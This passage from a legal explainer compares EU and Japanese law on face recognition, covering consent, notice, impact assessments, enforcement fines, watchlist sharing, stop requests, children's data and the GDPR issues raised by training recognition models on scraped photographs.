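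The data protection impact assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to reduce those risks. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the controller must consult its supervisory authority under Article 36. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply and can take six more in complex cases.

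In 2023 the AEPD fined GSMA, the organiser of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, €200,000 because its data protection impact assessment for face matching at the 2021 event did not properly examine necessity or risk. The Omnibus would replace the national lists of processing that needs an assessment with a single EU list. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS support a single list but object to letting the Commission modify it.

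The rules on notice depend on where the data come from. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person must give the information at the time of collection. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else and usually allows a month at most. In C-422/24, a case about ticket inspectors' body cameras in Stockholm, the Court held in December 2025 that filming people counts as collecting data from them, so a camera operator cannot use the later deadline. The operator can put the essential information on a sign and the rest on a website or in a leaflet, but people must be able to see the sign before they are filmed. If a shop receives a suspect's photograph from elsewhere in the trade, Article 14 governs that photograph.

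The controller has to tell visitors that software is computing templates from their faces, so a sign that mentions only video surveillance is not enough. The controller also has to state its purposes, its legal basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights people have, including the right to withdraw consent.

The Omnibus would relax these duties for simple relationships, but face recognition is unlikely to benefit. The Commission's version excludes processing likely to create a high risk from this relaxation, according to a table by the law firm William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus – Key GDPR Proposals* (December 2025). The compromise text circulated by the Council Presidency on 21 May goes further and excludes all special category data (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

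### What makes explicit consent valid

Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Ticking a box can be enough for ordinary consent, but explicit consent needs an express statement, so walking past a sign about face recognition does not qualify. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines give examples of express statements, such as a signed document or a completed electronic form.

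Specific consent covers a particular purpose. If Ben agrees that his employer may use his template to open a door, the employer cannot use the same template to check when he comes back from lunch. Informed consent means he knows at least who the controller is, what data it will use and why, and that he can withdraw his consent. Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to prove that he consented.

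Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Ben enrolled in two minutes on his phone, the employer cannot require him to send a letter to head office to withdraw. After he withdraws, the employer must stop using his template and erase it unless another legal basis allows it to keep the data. A gallery that cannot delete one person's template is therefore unsuitable for processing based on consent.

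The hardest part of obtaining valid consent is giving people a free choice. In the Meta case (C-252/21), the Court held that users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need without having to give up the service altogether. Meta would have to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The EDPB's video guidelines are stricter on biometric authentication and require an alternative without constraint or extra cost. A gym does not offer an equivalent alternative if members can enter by face recognition all night but by card only until six.

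The same guidelines describe a building entrance where face recognition can rely on consent. Visitors who have consented press a button to start the face check, so the camera doesn't process people who never agreed. Everyone else uses a badge or key. The guidelines contrast this with a hotel that wants its cameras to recognise VIP guests on arrival. The VIPs have consented, but the system scans every other guest to find them, so the hotel would need the other guests' explicit consent too.

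The hotel's software has to compute a template of each person's face before it can check whether they have enrolled, so it also processes the faces of people who haven't consented. A consent form can't prevent this. The hotel has to design the entrance so that guests press a button, use a separate lane or present a phone before they are scanned.

Consent can also be invalid because of unequal power. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent should not provide a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. The EDPB similarly accepts employees' consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences at all.

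### What authorities and courts have decided

The Swedish school case shows that a signed consent form may not be enough to make face recognition lawful. In autumn 2018, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå used a classroom camera for three weeks to register the attendance of 22 pupils. Its teachers spent an estimated 17,000 hours a year taking attendance by hand. The pupils' guardians had given explicit consent, and pupils could opt out.

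The Swedish data protection authority found the consent invalid because pupils depend on the school for their grades, education and future. It also found that the school could register attendance in less intrusive ways, and that it had neither assessed the risks properly nor consulted the authority in advance. In August 2019 it fined the municipality's school board 200,000 kronor, then about €19,000. The fine was small, but the trial was also small and Swedish law caps fines on public bodies.

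A court in Marseille reached the same view of consent in February 2020, when it annulled a regional council's decision to test face recognition gates at two high schools. In June 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined a car dealership €120,000, partly for using face recognition to record its workers' attendance, because Italian law had no provision allowing the use of biometric data for that purpose.

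In 2020 Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, installed cameras in several dozen shops, without asking for consent, to detect people whom criminal courts had banned from entering. The system computed a facial template for everyone who came in and compared it with those of the banned people. If there was no match, the system deleted the template within a fraction of a second, according to the company.

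The company argued that it was enforcing court orders and protecting the public. The AEPD answered that the orders bound only the convicted people, while the cameras processed the faces of all customers, including children, and of the staff. Neither the legal claims exception nor the one for substantial public interest reached that far, since no law authorised the scanning. The fine came to €3.15 million:

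| Infringement | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis or exception (Articles 6 and 9) | €2,000,000 |
| More data than necessary (Article 5) | €500,000 |
| No data protection by design (Article 25) | €500,000 |
| Inadequate notice (Articles 12 and 13) | €100,000 |
| Inadequate impact assessment (Article 35) | €50,000 |

Mercadona paid a fine of €2.52 million in July 2021, after a 20 per cent reduction for voluntary payment. The decision makes it hard for any retailer to argue that fast deletion makes face recognition lawful. It does not settle what a parliament could authorise by law, with suitable safeguards.

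An organisation can be fined over its use of face recognition even when people volunteer for it. Aena, which operates Spain's airports, had let passengers at several airports enrol their faces and then pass security and boarding without showing documents. In November 2025 the AEPD fined it €10,043,002 under Article 35 and ordered it to suspend the processing until it had carried out a valid impact assessment. Aena had produced assessments, but the AEPD considered that they did not show why it needed to search a central database of passengers when one-to-one checks could serve the purpose. Aena said it would challenge the decision in court.

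The amount is about 200 times Mercadona's fine for the same type of infringement, even before the discount. The size of the companies and projects explains part of the difference, but an organisation can no longer treat the assessment as a formality to complete after buying the system.

In September 2025, the Garante temporarily restricted a similar boarding service at Milan's Linate airport. That operator also stored passengers' templates centrally, outside the passengers' control. On central storage, the Garante could rely on a 2024 EDPB opinion.

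### Where an airport may keep the templates

The EDPB adopted Opinion 11/2024 in May 2024 at the request of the French authority. It examines four ways of storing the templates of passengers who have chosen to enrol:

| Place of storage | Who can unlock the template | Type of comparison | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger's own device | The passenger | Verification | Can comply |
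| A central airport database, with each template encrypted | Only the passenger, who holds the key | Verification | Can comply |
| A central airport database | The airport operator | Identification | Does not comply |
| A cloud database | The airline or its cloud provider | Identification | Does not comply |

The encrypted database works roughly as follows. At enrolment the airport checks the passenger's passport, computes a template and encrypts it with a key that only she keeps, for example in a code on her phone. At the gate she presents the code. The gate decrypts her template, compares it with her face and deletes the decrypted copy. A thief who copies the whole database gets only unreadable files, because the keys are on thousands of passengers' phones.

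In the two arrangements that fail, the operator or its supplier can read every template, so a single intrusion could expose all enrolled passengers. The software must also search for each passenger among many others. The EDPB concluded that airports could speed up boarding in less intrusive ways and that the convenience did not justify these risks, even where the operator deletes the templates shortly after the flight. Long storage is a further problem where a cloud database keeps the templates for as long as the customer has an account.

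Passing this test does not make a system lawful, because the opinion covers storage periods, security and data protection by design but not the choice of legal basis. An airport that stores every template on passengers' phones still needs an Article 6 basis, an Article 9 exception and a separate route for people who don't enrol. The EDPB also notes that EU law does not generally require airlines to match the name on a boarding pass with an identity document. Where national law doesn't require that check either, the EDPB considers a biometric version excessive.

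### The proposed exception for verification under a person's control

The Digital Omnibus would write much of this distinction into law. According to William Fry, the Commission's proposed Article 9(2)(l) would allow biometric processing that is necessary to confirm a person's identity, where the biometric data or the means of verification are "under the sole control of the data subject". The reference to "means" covers the encrypted database, because the passenger holds the key. The Commission's recital also accepts that the controller may learn the data for a very limited time during the check.

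The proposal would matter most where consent is weak. Suppose an employer in a country without special legislation stores each employee's face template on the employee's own card, and the door checks the template against the employee's face. Today the employer has to argue that its staff consented freely. Under the proposal it could rely on Article 9(2)(l), with legitimate interests as the Article 6 basis, but it would still have to show that the face check was necessary.

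The two EU data protection bodies welcomed the exception in their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard adds that they wanted the recital to say that controllers should use less intrusive verification methods where reasonable.

The Presidency text of May 2026 took up that request and tightened the exception in other ways. The article now refers to "one-to-one verification" and to any safeguards in EU or national law. Under the recital, controllers should prefer methods without biometrics where possible. The recital defines sole control as requiring that the person effectively decides when and how the controller uses the data, and that the controller has no technical means to read the data in decrypted form or use them outside the comparison.

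A strict reading of that definition would exclude the encrypted airport database, because the gate briefly holds a decrypted template while comparing it. Yet the Council of the EU draft gives encrypted storage by the controller as an example of sole control. The sensible reading is that the gate may decrypt the template for the comparison but nobody may extract it. Comparing the template inside a sealed hardware module would be the safest choice under either reading.

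In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), one member state complained about the requirements added to Article 9(2)(l) and asked whether the proposal as a whole still simplified anything. The May text is a draft, so anyone designing a system around the exception should work from the Council's October position and expect negotiations with Parliament to change that wording.

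The travel industry objects to the whole model. In a statement reprinted in ATC News' *New Travel Industry Coalition Calls for EU Digital Omnibus to Enable Secure* (2026), the airline association IATA, the airport association ACI Europe and the technology companies Amadeus, IDEMIA and SITA warn of unintended restrictions on voluntary biometrics. The three companies have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell technology to airports and airlines, but the complaint about queues is real. In *Digital Omnibus*, IATA managers Cairney and Jouannin argue that passengers could no longer share their data once for the entire journey and would have to present their credentials again at check-in, security and boarding.

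They ask the legislators to allow "one-to-some" matching with consent, which means searching a limited group, such as the passengers on one flight. This carries less risk of error than searching a national database. At a false-match rate of one in 100,000, a stranger at a gate for 200 passengers has about a 0.2 per cent chance of matching one of them. But it is still identification, and someone other than the passenger has to hold 200 readable templates.

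The industry's argument is weaker on the law than on convenience. The exceptions in Article 9(2) are alternatives, so explicit consent would still be available if the new one were added. The main obstacle to a shared gallery today is the security reasoning in Opinion 11/2024, which would remain even if Parliament deleted Article 9(2)(l). The coalition has better grounds for fearing that authorities would treat the new exception as the standard for all biometric checks, and the preference for other methods stated in the recital would encourage them to do so. Cairney and Jouannin expect a deal between Council and Parliament in the first quarter of 2027, which looks optimistic because Parliament's position isn't due until February.

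### Uses that the AI Act bans or treats as high-risk

A deployment that satisfies the GDPR can still break the AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of that Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, as well as sorting people by their biometric data to deduce traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It also bans the police from identifying people remotely in public spaces in real time, except for narrow purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Annex III treats other remote identification as high-risk, along with any lawful emotion recognition or categorisation by sensitive characteristics, but leaves out systems that only verify a claimed identity. The duties for these high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through a separate amendment. The Council gave the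 amendment its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it has been in force since July, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The delay does not affect the GDPR, so a shop that starts scanning faces in the meantime needs its legal basis, exception and impact assessment from the first day.

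## Giving notice, obtaining consent and handling stop requests in Japan

A supermarket in Japan may compute a template of every customer's face, as Mercadona did in Spain, without asking for consent if it follows the APPI's current rules on purpose, notice and fair collection.

The 2026 amendment keeps this approach. Once its main part takes effect, by July 2028, businesses will have to give fuller notice before they handle face templates. Many people will also be able to make a business stop using their templates even if the business has not broken any rules.

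### The steps that apply today

An operator of a face recognition system has four things to do:

1. Specify the purpose (Article 17).
2. Collect the data properly (Article 20).
3. Notify people of the purpose or publish it (Article 21).
4. Obtain consent, unless an exception applies, before using the data for a new purpose (Article 18), giving them to a third party (Article 27) or sending them abroad (Article 28).

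The PPC's *犯罪予防や安全確保のための顔識別機能付きカメラシステムの利用について* (2023) explains how these steps apply to cameras that search for listed people. It covers cameras used to prevent crime or find missing people in places such as stations and airports, where the operator can't realistically ask every passer-by for consent. It separates legal duties from steps that are only desirable, which include impact assessments and the search for a less intrusive method. In the EU, those two steps can end a project.

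Under Article 17, the purpose must be specific enough for people to foresee what will happen to their data. The operator must disclose that it uses face recognition and why, at least in terms such as "crime prevention" or "searching for missing persons". It may also name the crime, such as shoplifting, but doesn't have to. The operator must also consider the purpose of each set of data separately, because the gallery may contain templates from other sources, such as photographs in news reports.

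Article 20 bans improper collection of personal information. A business can comply without a sign if its camera is obviously a camera, but not if the camera is hidden in an advertising screen. The article also requires consent for collecting special care-required information, which includes a person's arrest. A shop that adds someone's arrest to its watchlist therefore needs that person's consent, unless an exception applies, such as the one for protecting life, body or property when consent is hard to obtain.

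Article 21 lets the operator publish the purpose in advance or notify people promptly after collecting the data. A web page about one click from the company's home page can be enough. Ordinary security cameras usually need no notice because their purpose is obvious. The PPC does not extend this exemption to face recognition, because people cannot tell by looking at a camera that it computes templates. An operator may also keep the purpose secret if publishing it would endanger people or harm the operator's legitimate interests, but the PPC wants operators to use that exception cautiously.

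A shop that buys face recognition software in June needs consent or an exception before it can run its May footage through the software. The shop collected that footage for ordinary surveillance, so computing templates from it is a new purpose under Article 18.

Even an operator that takes all four steps can lose in court. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that photographing someone without permission is unlawful if the intrusion exceeds what people should have to tolerate in society. Courts consider factors such as the place, the purpose, the method and the need for the picture. In 2023 the PPC knew of no judgment that applied this test to face recognition for crime prevention. But it considers the same factors relevant to Article 20 and to Article 19, which forbids using personal information in ways likely to encourage unlawful or unjust acts. Putting a camera in a changing room or tracking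 particular customers for commercial reasons could breach both articles.

Businesses have less guidance on identifying people for commercial purposes. The PPC's document does not cover marketing, and a 2022 guidebook on commercial camera use by the economy and communications ministries (経済産業省・総務省) excludes images that a business collects to identify particular people. A department store that wants to greet its best customers by name must therefore rely mainly on the Act and the PPC's general guidelines.

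### Sending templates abroad

Article 28 can apply to a business that did not intend to share any data. Suppose a shop in Osaka hires an American company to run its facial matching. If the contractor were in Japan, an exception to Article 27 would let the shop give it the data without consent. That exception does not apply to Article 28, so the shop needs its customers' consent to the transfer or another legal ground for it.

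To obtain valid consent for a transfer abroad, a shop would have to tell people which country will receive the data, how that country protects personal information and what safeguards the recipient applies. It can't do this with every visitor, so it can instead bind the contractor to standards equivalent to the APPI's and check regularly that the contractor meets them. Transfers to the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom need neither step, because the PPC has recognised their protection as equivalent, but the ordinary rules in Article 27 still apply.

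### What counts as consent

The APPI does not define consent. The PPC's general guidelines describe it as a person's indication that they agree to the business handling their personal information in the way it has explained. The business must obtain consent by a reasonable and appropriate method that gives the person the information they need to decide. The guidelines accept a spoken "yes", a signed form, an email, a ticked box or a tap on a screen.

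Japan's standard for consent is closer to ordinary consent under the GDPR than to explicit consent, and in some respects weaker than both. Japanese guidance for hospitals accepts implied consent to some sharing of patient data if the hospital has displayed its purposes and the patient has not objected. But the PPC does not let a company email its customers and treat anyone who does not reply by a deadline as having agreed.

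| | Explicit consent under the GDPR | Consent under the APPI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An express statement | Any clear indication; implied consent in some settings |
| When a business needs it for templates | Often before it computes any | Mainly for new purposes, third parties and transfers abroad |
| Imbalance of power | Can make consent invalid | No general statutory rule |
| Withdrawal | At any time, as easily as giving it | No general statutory right |

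The difference matters most at work. Aiko's employer in Tokyo does not need her consent to compute a facial template for the office door, as long as it has told her the purpose. If it asks for consent anyway and she signs, the APPI has no general presumption that her consent is invalid because she is an employee.

Under the amendment, a person who agreed beforehand to the creation of a template will generally be unable to exercise the new right to demand, without giving a reason, that its use stop. Japanese employers will therefore have a reason to ask for consent they don't otherwise need.

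### Running a watchlist

Article 18 limits a watchlist to people whose data the operator needs for its stated purpose. The PPC's 2023 document recommends that operators write criteria that different staff would apply in the same way, and that they restrict a crime prevention list to people who are highly likely to commit the crime in question.

"Behaves suspiciously" is a poor criterion because it could catch people whose disability affects how they move or act, and treating them as suspects could breach Article 19. "Left the shop with unpaid goods, as a manager confirmed on video" is much safer. The public can also object to practices that the law allows. In September 2021, following public criticism, the railway company JR East dropped a plan to detect people on its premises who had been released from prison after serious crimes.

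Because a match is only an estimate, the PPC recommends that staff compare the images by eye before they approach anyone. Most systems keep a facial image with each template for this purpose.

Article 22 requires the operator to try to delete data that it no longer needs. The guidance applies this to two groups:

- The operator should delete the images and templates of people who match nobody on the list without delay.
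- For people on the list, the period can depend on how often such offenders reoffend and how long they usually take to come back. If it turns out that someone did not commit the theft, the operator should remove that person early.

The document sets no maximum retention period. In the judgments it reviews on ordinary cameras, operators had kept footage for between 90 hours and 45 days, and the court in the 45-day case did not count the period against the operator. These figures offer little guidance for watchlists, which are useful only if the data is kept until the person returns. An operator that chooses one year should be able to explain why six months would be too short.

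### Sharing a watchlist

Once a shop organises its templates into a searchable database, Article 27 covers everything it takes out of that database. Messaging the shop next door "red coat, stole whisky on 3 May" counts as providing personal data if the description comes from the watchlist. Storing the descriptions in a separate file does not change this if a shared number easily links them to the faces.

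Shoplifters are unlikely to consent to sharing, so the shop needs another lawful way to share their data. The table shows how the amendment changes the main options.

| Route | Now | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal demand, such as a warrant or police inquiry | No consent needed | No change |
| Protection of life, body or property | No consent needed if it is hard to obtain | Also available if there is good reason not to ask |
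| Contractor | No consent needed within the purpose; the shop must supervise | Contractor also has a direct duty to stay within its task |
| Joint use by a defined group | No consent needed after advance notice | No change |
| Opt-out provision | Possible after notice and a filing with the PPC, with exceptions | Banned for specified biometric personal information |

Disclosing personal data in response to a formal request can still carry legal risk. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a damages claim after a mayor gave a person's criminal record to a bar association at its request. The PPC advises operators to check that they disclose only information related to the request.

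The exception for life, body or property requires a separate decision each time, so it suits an urgent warning better than a permanent shared list. Businesses that keep such a list usually rely on joint use, which lets a defined group work with the same data. They must announce in advance that they share data, which items they share, who belongs to the group, what they use the data for and who is responsible for managing the data. Three bookshops in Shibuya, Tokyo, began sharing the facial data of suspected shoplifters in 2019, and the PPC's expert panel heard about their project while preparing the 2023 guidance.

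The group must be no larger than its purpose requires. The PPC says it will not readily accept a list that covers the whole country or an entire region, even if only one type of shop uses it. The same answer appears in *企業におけるカメラ画像利活用の際の実務ポイント*, a Q&A from a 2023 seminar by JIPDEC, a Japanese data protection and digital business organisation. The question was about one person who commits large thefts over a wide area.

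A group can justify a wider list with evidence about which goods thieves take, where the thefts occur and whether the listed people are likely to steal from the other shops. A chain should apply the same reasoning to its own branches, since a theft at a Sapporo branch is not a good reason to search for the thief at a branch in Okinawa.

Businesses already cannot rely on an opt-out to provide special care-required information, including arrest records, to third parties. The amended Article 27(2) will extend this restriction to specified biometric personal information, the new category aimed at face templates. The change matters more to data brokers than to groups of shops, because shops can still share data through joint use. Unlawful sharing may also lead to an administrative surcharge once the amendment applies.

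The amendment also adds an exception for sharing that is clearly not against the person's wishes. Watanabe's examples include a booking site that passes a guest's details to the hotel. An airline might argue that a passenger who enrols for face boarding expects the airport to receive her template. PPC rules will set the limits, and both Houses of the Diet have asked that sharing under this exception be kept to the minimum necessary.

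### Rewriting a sign that says only "face recognition in use"

The new Article 21-2 requires a business to notify people, or make the information easily available to them, before it handles specified biometric personal information. The current Article 21 allows notice promptly after collection. This change affects where a business can put a sign, because a camera may compute a template as soon as a customer comes into view.

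Kita Mart, a fictional supermarket, has a sign at its door that reads only "Face recognition in use". The table compares the sign with the current duties and with the main items in Article 21-2, as Watanabe lists them.

| Information | On the sign? | Now | Under Article 21-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and address of the business, and its representative's name | No | Must be available, at least on request | Required in advance |
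| That the business handles face templates | Only by implication | Stated purpose must mention face recognition | Required in advance |
| Purpose | No | Kita Mart must publish it or notify people | Required in advance |
| Which bodily features the data describe | No | No specific duty | Required in advance |
| How to request access, correction or a stop | No | Must be available, at least on request | Required in advance |

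The sign could be lawful under the present Act if Kita Mart's website contains everything else, because putting the information on the premises is desirable but not compulsory. If the website does not mention face recognition, the shop is already in breach of Article 21, because "in use" does not state what the system is for.

A better sign would read:

> Face recognition cameras operate beyond this point. Kita Mart computes a face template from the camera images of everyone who enters. The template is numerical data about the appearance of your face, including your eyes, nose and mouth. We use it to prevent shoplifting by looking for people whom a manager has confirmed on video as leaving this shop with unpaid goods. If you do not match anyone on our list, we delete your template immediately. We keep the data of people on the list for up to one year. You can ask to see or correct your data,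 or ask us to stop using or delete them, at the service desk, by calling 03-0000-0000 or by scanning this code. Kita Mart Co., Ltd., 1-2-3 Kitamachi, Tokyo. Representative director: Ken Mori.

The sentences about deletion and the one-year limit go beyond the items in the table. The PPC's 2023 guidance recommends publishing such details, at least online, and most customers will want to know what happens to their own template. Kita Mart must also make sure the sentences are true. If it shares the list with other shops, it must publish the joint-use details too.

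The sign should be outside the cameras' range and large enough for customers to read on the way in. If it is beside a ceiling camera, the system may scan customers before they can read it.

Committees of both Houses of the Diet addressed notice in resolutions attached to the bill, both of which Watanabe reproduces. In its resolution of 21 May 2026, the lower house committee asked the government to ensure that businesses put clear notices near cameras and sensors, disclosing that they handle these data and explaining how to ask them to stop. In its resolution of 8 July, the upper house committee also called for notices in places where the people detected by the device can easily see them. These resolutions do not bind businesses, but they indicate what the PPC's rules are likely to require.

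According to Watanabe's account of the debate, the government said it planned to use PPC rules to require notices at places such as the entrances of premises with cameras. The PPC's secretariat was still working on its approach to those rules in October 2026, so a company that orders new signs now should check later drafts and the final rules before the main part takes effect.

Under Article 4 of the amendment's supplementary provisions, notices and consents from before that date remain valid if they meet the new standard. Kita Mart's old sign would not meet that standard. Aiko's employer should check whether its staff received all the required information when they enrolled.

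### Stop requests without a violation

Article 35 already lets a person ask a business to stop using or delete their data, but only if the business obtained the data improperly, used them for the wrong purpose or no longer needs them, or if its handling threatens the person's rights or legitimate interests. A customer whom Kita Mart listed by mistake therefore has a good case today, while someone it caught stealing last month generally doesn't.

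Under the amended Article 35(7), a person no longer needs a reason to ask a business to stop using a template, delete it or stop giving it to third parties, if the data are specified biometric personal information. If the request is justified, Article 35(8) requires the business to act without delay. There are exceptions, including one for people who agreed beforehand. Watanabe also reports exceptions connected with criminal investigations and national security.

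A shoplifter may be able to have his own entry deleted from a shop's watchlist simply by asking, which would remove much of the list's value. A shop should not assume that the exception for consent or the one for criminal investigations applies, because he did not consent to the entry and a private list against theft is not obviously part of a criminal investigation.

The shop might also argue that its data fall outside the new right. As PwC notes, the right covers only "retained personal data", which are roughly data that the business has the power to disclose, correct and delete. A Cabinet Order excludes data if merely revealing that they exist could endanger someone or encourage unlawful acts. The PPC's 2023 document suggests that a list of people seen carrying dangerous objects, kept to prevent terrorism, might be excluded, but stresses that such cases are exceptional. Kita Mart would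 struggle to make this argument about ordinary shoplifting, especially with a sign at its door inviting people to ask about their data.

### Matching a face in order to delete it

A person who asks a shop to stop processing their face may first have to let the shop process it again, a practical problem that members of both Houses raised in the Diet. Suppose Ben asks Kita Mart to delete his template. The watchlist contains templates and entry numbers but no names, so to find his entry, the shop has to ask him for a photograph, compute a new template from it and search the whole list.

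According to Watanabe, the government answered that a business may handle the data temporarily to delete them but may not use them for any other purpose. Kita Mart can therefore search for Ben, but it cannot add his new photograph to the watchlist or use it to improve its software. The PPC had already suggested this method for access requests in 2023. It also said that businesses need not collect names just to answer later requests.

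Although this answer makes the search lawful, the search can still give wrong results. At the false-match rate in the earlier shop example, an unlisted person has about a 1 per cent chance of matching someone on a list of 1,000. If 200 unlisted people send requests, the shop can expect about two false matches. It might then delete the wrong entry or tell an innocent person that he is on a list of thieves. A poor photograph can also cause the search to miss a real match, so that the shop tells Ben it has no template of him when it does.

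Staff should therefore compare the photograph with the stored facial image before the shop deletes anything. The shop also needs to check that the photograph shows the person making the request. Otherwise an employer or a jealous partner could send someone else's picture to find out whether that person is on the list.

Deleting Ben's template also does not stop the system from scanning him. When he returns the next day, it will compute another template to check him against the list. If the shop deletes this template at once without storing it in a database, it is probably not retained personal data, so Article 35(7) would not apply to it. To recognise Ben and leave him out of future searches, the system would have to keep the template he asked the shop to delete. The new right therefore works much better for removing someone from a gallery than for letting them enter a shop unscanned.

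### Children under 16

Under current guidance, a business generally needs a guardian's consent for children up to about 12 to 15, depending on the circumstances. Under the new Article 40-2, the business will in principle have to deal with the guardian of anyone under 16 when the Act requires notice or consent, and when it handles access and stop requests.

The new rule does not require consent in every case. A supermarket that may scan adults without consent does not need a parent's consent to scan a 14-year-old. But a gym that wants to pass a 15-year-old member's template to a partner company will need a parent's consent, unless an exception applies.

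Article 35(9) separately allows stop requests for the data of under-16s, even if the business has not violated the Act. This right covers all their retained personal data, including ordinary photographs. A business can refuse in some cases, for example if stopping would seriously disrupt its proper operations. A gym that has a parent's consent to face entry should therefore still be able to switch the child to a card.

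Under Articles 5 and 6 of the supplementary provisions, some earlier consents will count as given by the guardian, and some earlier notices as received by the guardian. Businesses will have to check which of their records qualify.

Members of the Diet asked about violent parents who consent on a child's behalf. As Watanabe reports, the government replied that parents can't consent if a court has ended or suspended their parental authority, but that otherwise the law lets them. Article 58-3 will require businesses and guardians to give priority to the child's best interests.

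The business also has to know who is under 16. It cannot comply if it never asks, but asking every customer for identification would mean collecting far more data than it needs. The government said that no single method of checking age would suit every service and promised guidelines with factors and examples. For a gym, a date of birth on the membership form may be enough. A shop with cameras at the door has no such form, and if it estimated visitors' ages from their faces, it would have to explain that additional use of facial data on its sign.

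## Training a model on faces under EU law

Face recognition models are usually trained on photographs of people other than those the finished product will recognise. Aiko's employer needs templates of its own staff, but the software company needed photographs of thousands of strangers before it had a product to sell. Those strangers will never walk past the door camera, so the developer cannot inform them with a sign or ask for their consent at the entrance.

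The GDPR does not yet have a rule written for AI training, so a developer has to apply the ordinary rules to everything it does with the pictures. The EDPB explained some of them in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The AI Act's ban on certain kinds of scraping has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus clauses on training are still a proposal.

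### What the developer has to justify

Suppose a developer in Lyon copies two million photographs of 50,000 people from the web, trains a recognition network on them and measures its errors. The developer then sells the network to a bank, which enrols the faces of its staff.

| Act | What happens to the faces | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | The developer copies photographs and captions | Not on biometric grounds. Contested: visible traits such as religious dress |
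| Computing templates in training | The network turns each photograph into a template many times over | Contested |
| Testing | The developer compares photographs of known people and counts the errors | Contested, but harder to deny than in training |
| Releasing the model | The bank receives the network's parameters | Only if the parameters still contain data of a kind that Article 9 covers |
| Enrolling people in a gallery | The bank stores a template of each employee | Yes for identification, and on the EDPB's view for verification too |

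Each act also needs a legal basis under Article 6. The developer is the controller for the first four acts, and the bank is the controller for the last. If the developer later asks the bank for its gallery to improve the product, the developer becomes a controller for that use because it has decided the purpose. The bank then needs a legal basis for handing over the templates, and an employee's consent to a face-recognition door does not provide one.

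The developer must also inform the people in the photographs. Because it did not collect the data from them, Article 14 of the GDPR applies, which normally gives it one month to do so. A developer that cannot contact 50,000 people can argue that contacting them would take disproportionate effort, but it must then at least publish the information.

### Whether training identifies the people in the training set

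Whether training has the purpose that Article 9(1) requires depends partly on how training works.

In a common method, the developer gives each of the 50,000 people a number and adds a temporary last layer to the network, with one row of parameters per person. The network computes a template from a photograph, and the last layer scores that template against all 50,000 rows. If a photograph of person 317 scores highest on the row for person 9,002, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that person 317's next template is closer to row 317. After many passes through the photographs, the developer removes the last layer. The remaining network can compute useful templates for people it has never processed.

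The developer's best argument against applying Article 9 is that it already knows which photographs show the same person, learns nothing about person 317, and could have used any other 50,000 people equally well. The developer can also argue that the purpose condition in Article 9(1) would be redundant if every computation of a template satisfied it, because Article 4(14) already requires biometric data to allow or confirm unique identification.

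The opposing argument is that each training step involves picking one person out of 50,000, with or without names. Article 9(1) also refers to identifying "a natural person", not the person whose data the controller is processing, so a developer that uses one person's face to build a tool for identifying others arguably has the purpose that the article describes.

Neither the judgment in C-252/21 nor Opinion 28/2024 settles the matter. The judgment concerned data that reveal sensitive facts, not the purpose condition for biometric data, and the EDPB excluded special category data from its analysis in the opinion.

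The wider reading is safer for recognition models, because the developer labels people individually and trains the network to tell them apart. Testing is even harder to defend, because the developer measures false matches by running the same one-to-one or one-to-many comparisons on real people that a customer would. The developer can argue only that it wants the error rate rather than the result of each comparison.

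Models for other tasks are easier to classify. A network trained to draw rectangles around faces does not have to distinguish one person from another. An age estimator computes long lists of numbers internally, but those lists are biometric data only if they can single someone out.

A developer that accepts that Article 9 applies has few exceptions available. It can recruit volunteers and obtain their explicit consent to training, and a separate consent if it also wants to publish the photographs. A university may be able to use the research exception in Article 9(2)(j), but only where EU or national law provides for the research and its safeguards.

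### Photographs that people have posted online

Scrapers most often invoke the exception in Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". In C-252/21 the Court asked whether the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public. A photograph may meet this test if the user deliberately opened their profile to everyone. It does not if it is visible only to chosen contacts, or is public only because the user never changed a default setting.

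If Aiko posts a beach photograph on an open profile, with Ben asleep in the background, Ben has made nothing public. Whoever scrapes a photograph cannot tell from the file whether the person shown posted it, and many photographs online come from friends, employers and newspapers. A Creative Commons licence does not help, because it gives the photographer's copyright permission, not the consent of the person in the picture.

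Aiko's own case is not much better for the scraper, because she published a picture but no template. The EDPB's 2023 guidelines on facial recognition in law enforcement state that publishing a photograph does not make public the biometric data that someone can compute from it. The guidelines interpret the equivalent exception in the directive on police data, but the same reasoning fits the GDPR. In C-446/21, decided in October 2024, the Court also held that a man's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation.

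The exception for data that people have made public themselves is more useful for what a photograph shows than for the templates computed from it. A politician who posts photographs of herself at her party's rally has made her political opinions public, so Article 9 would not bar a developer from copying the photographs on the ground that they reveal those opinions. The developer would still need another exception to compute templates from them if training falls under Article 9's rule on biometric data.

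### The three-step test in Opinion 28/2024

Most developers that scrape the web rely on legitimate interests as their Article 6 basis, since they cannot obtain consent from millions of people. Opinion 28/2024 accepts this in principle and sets out a three-step test.

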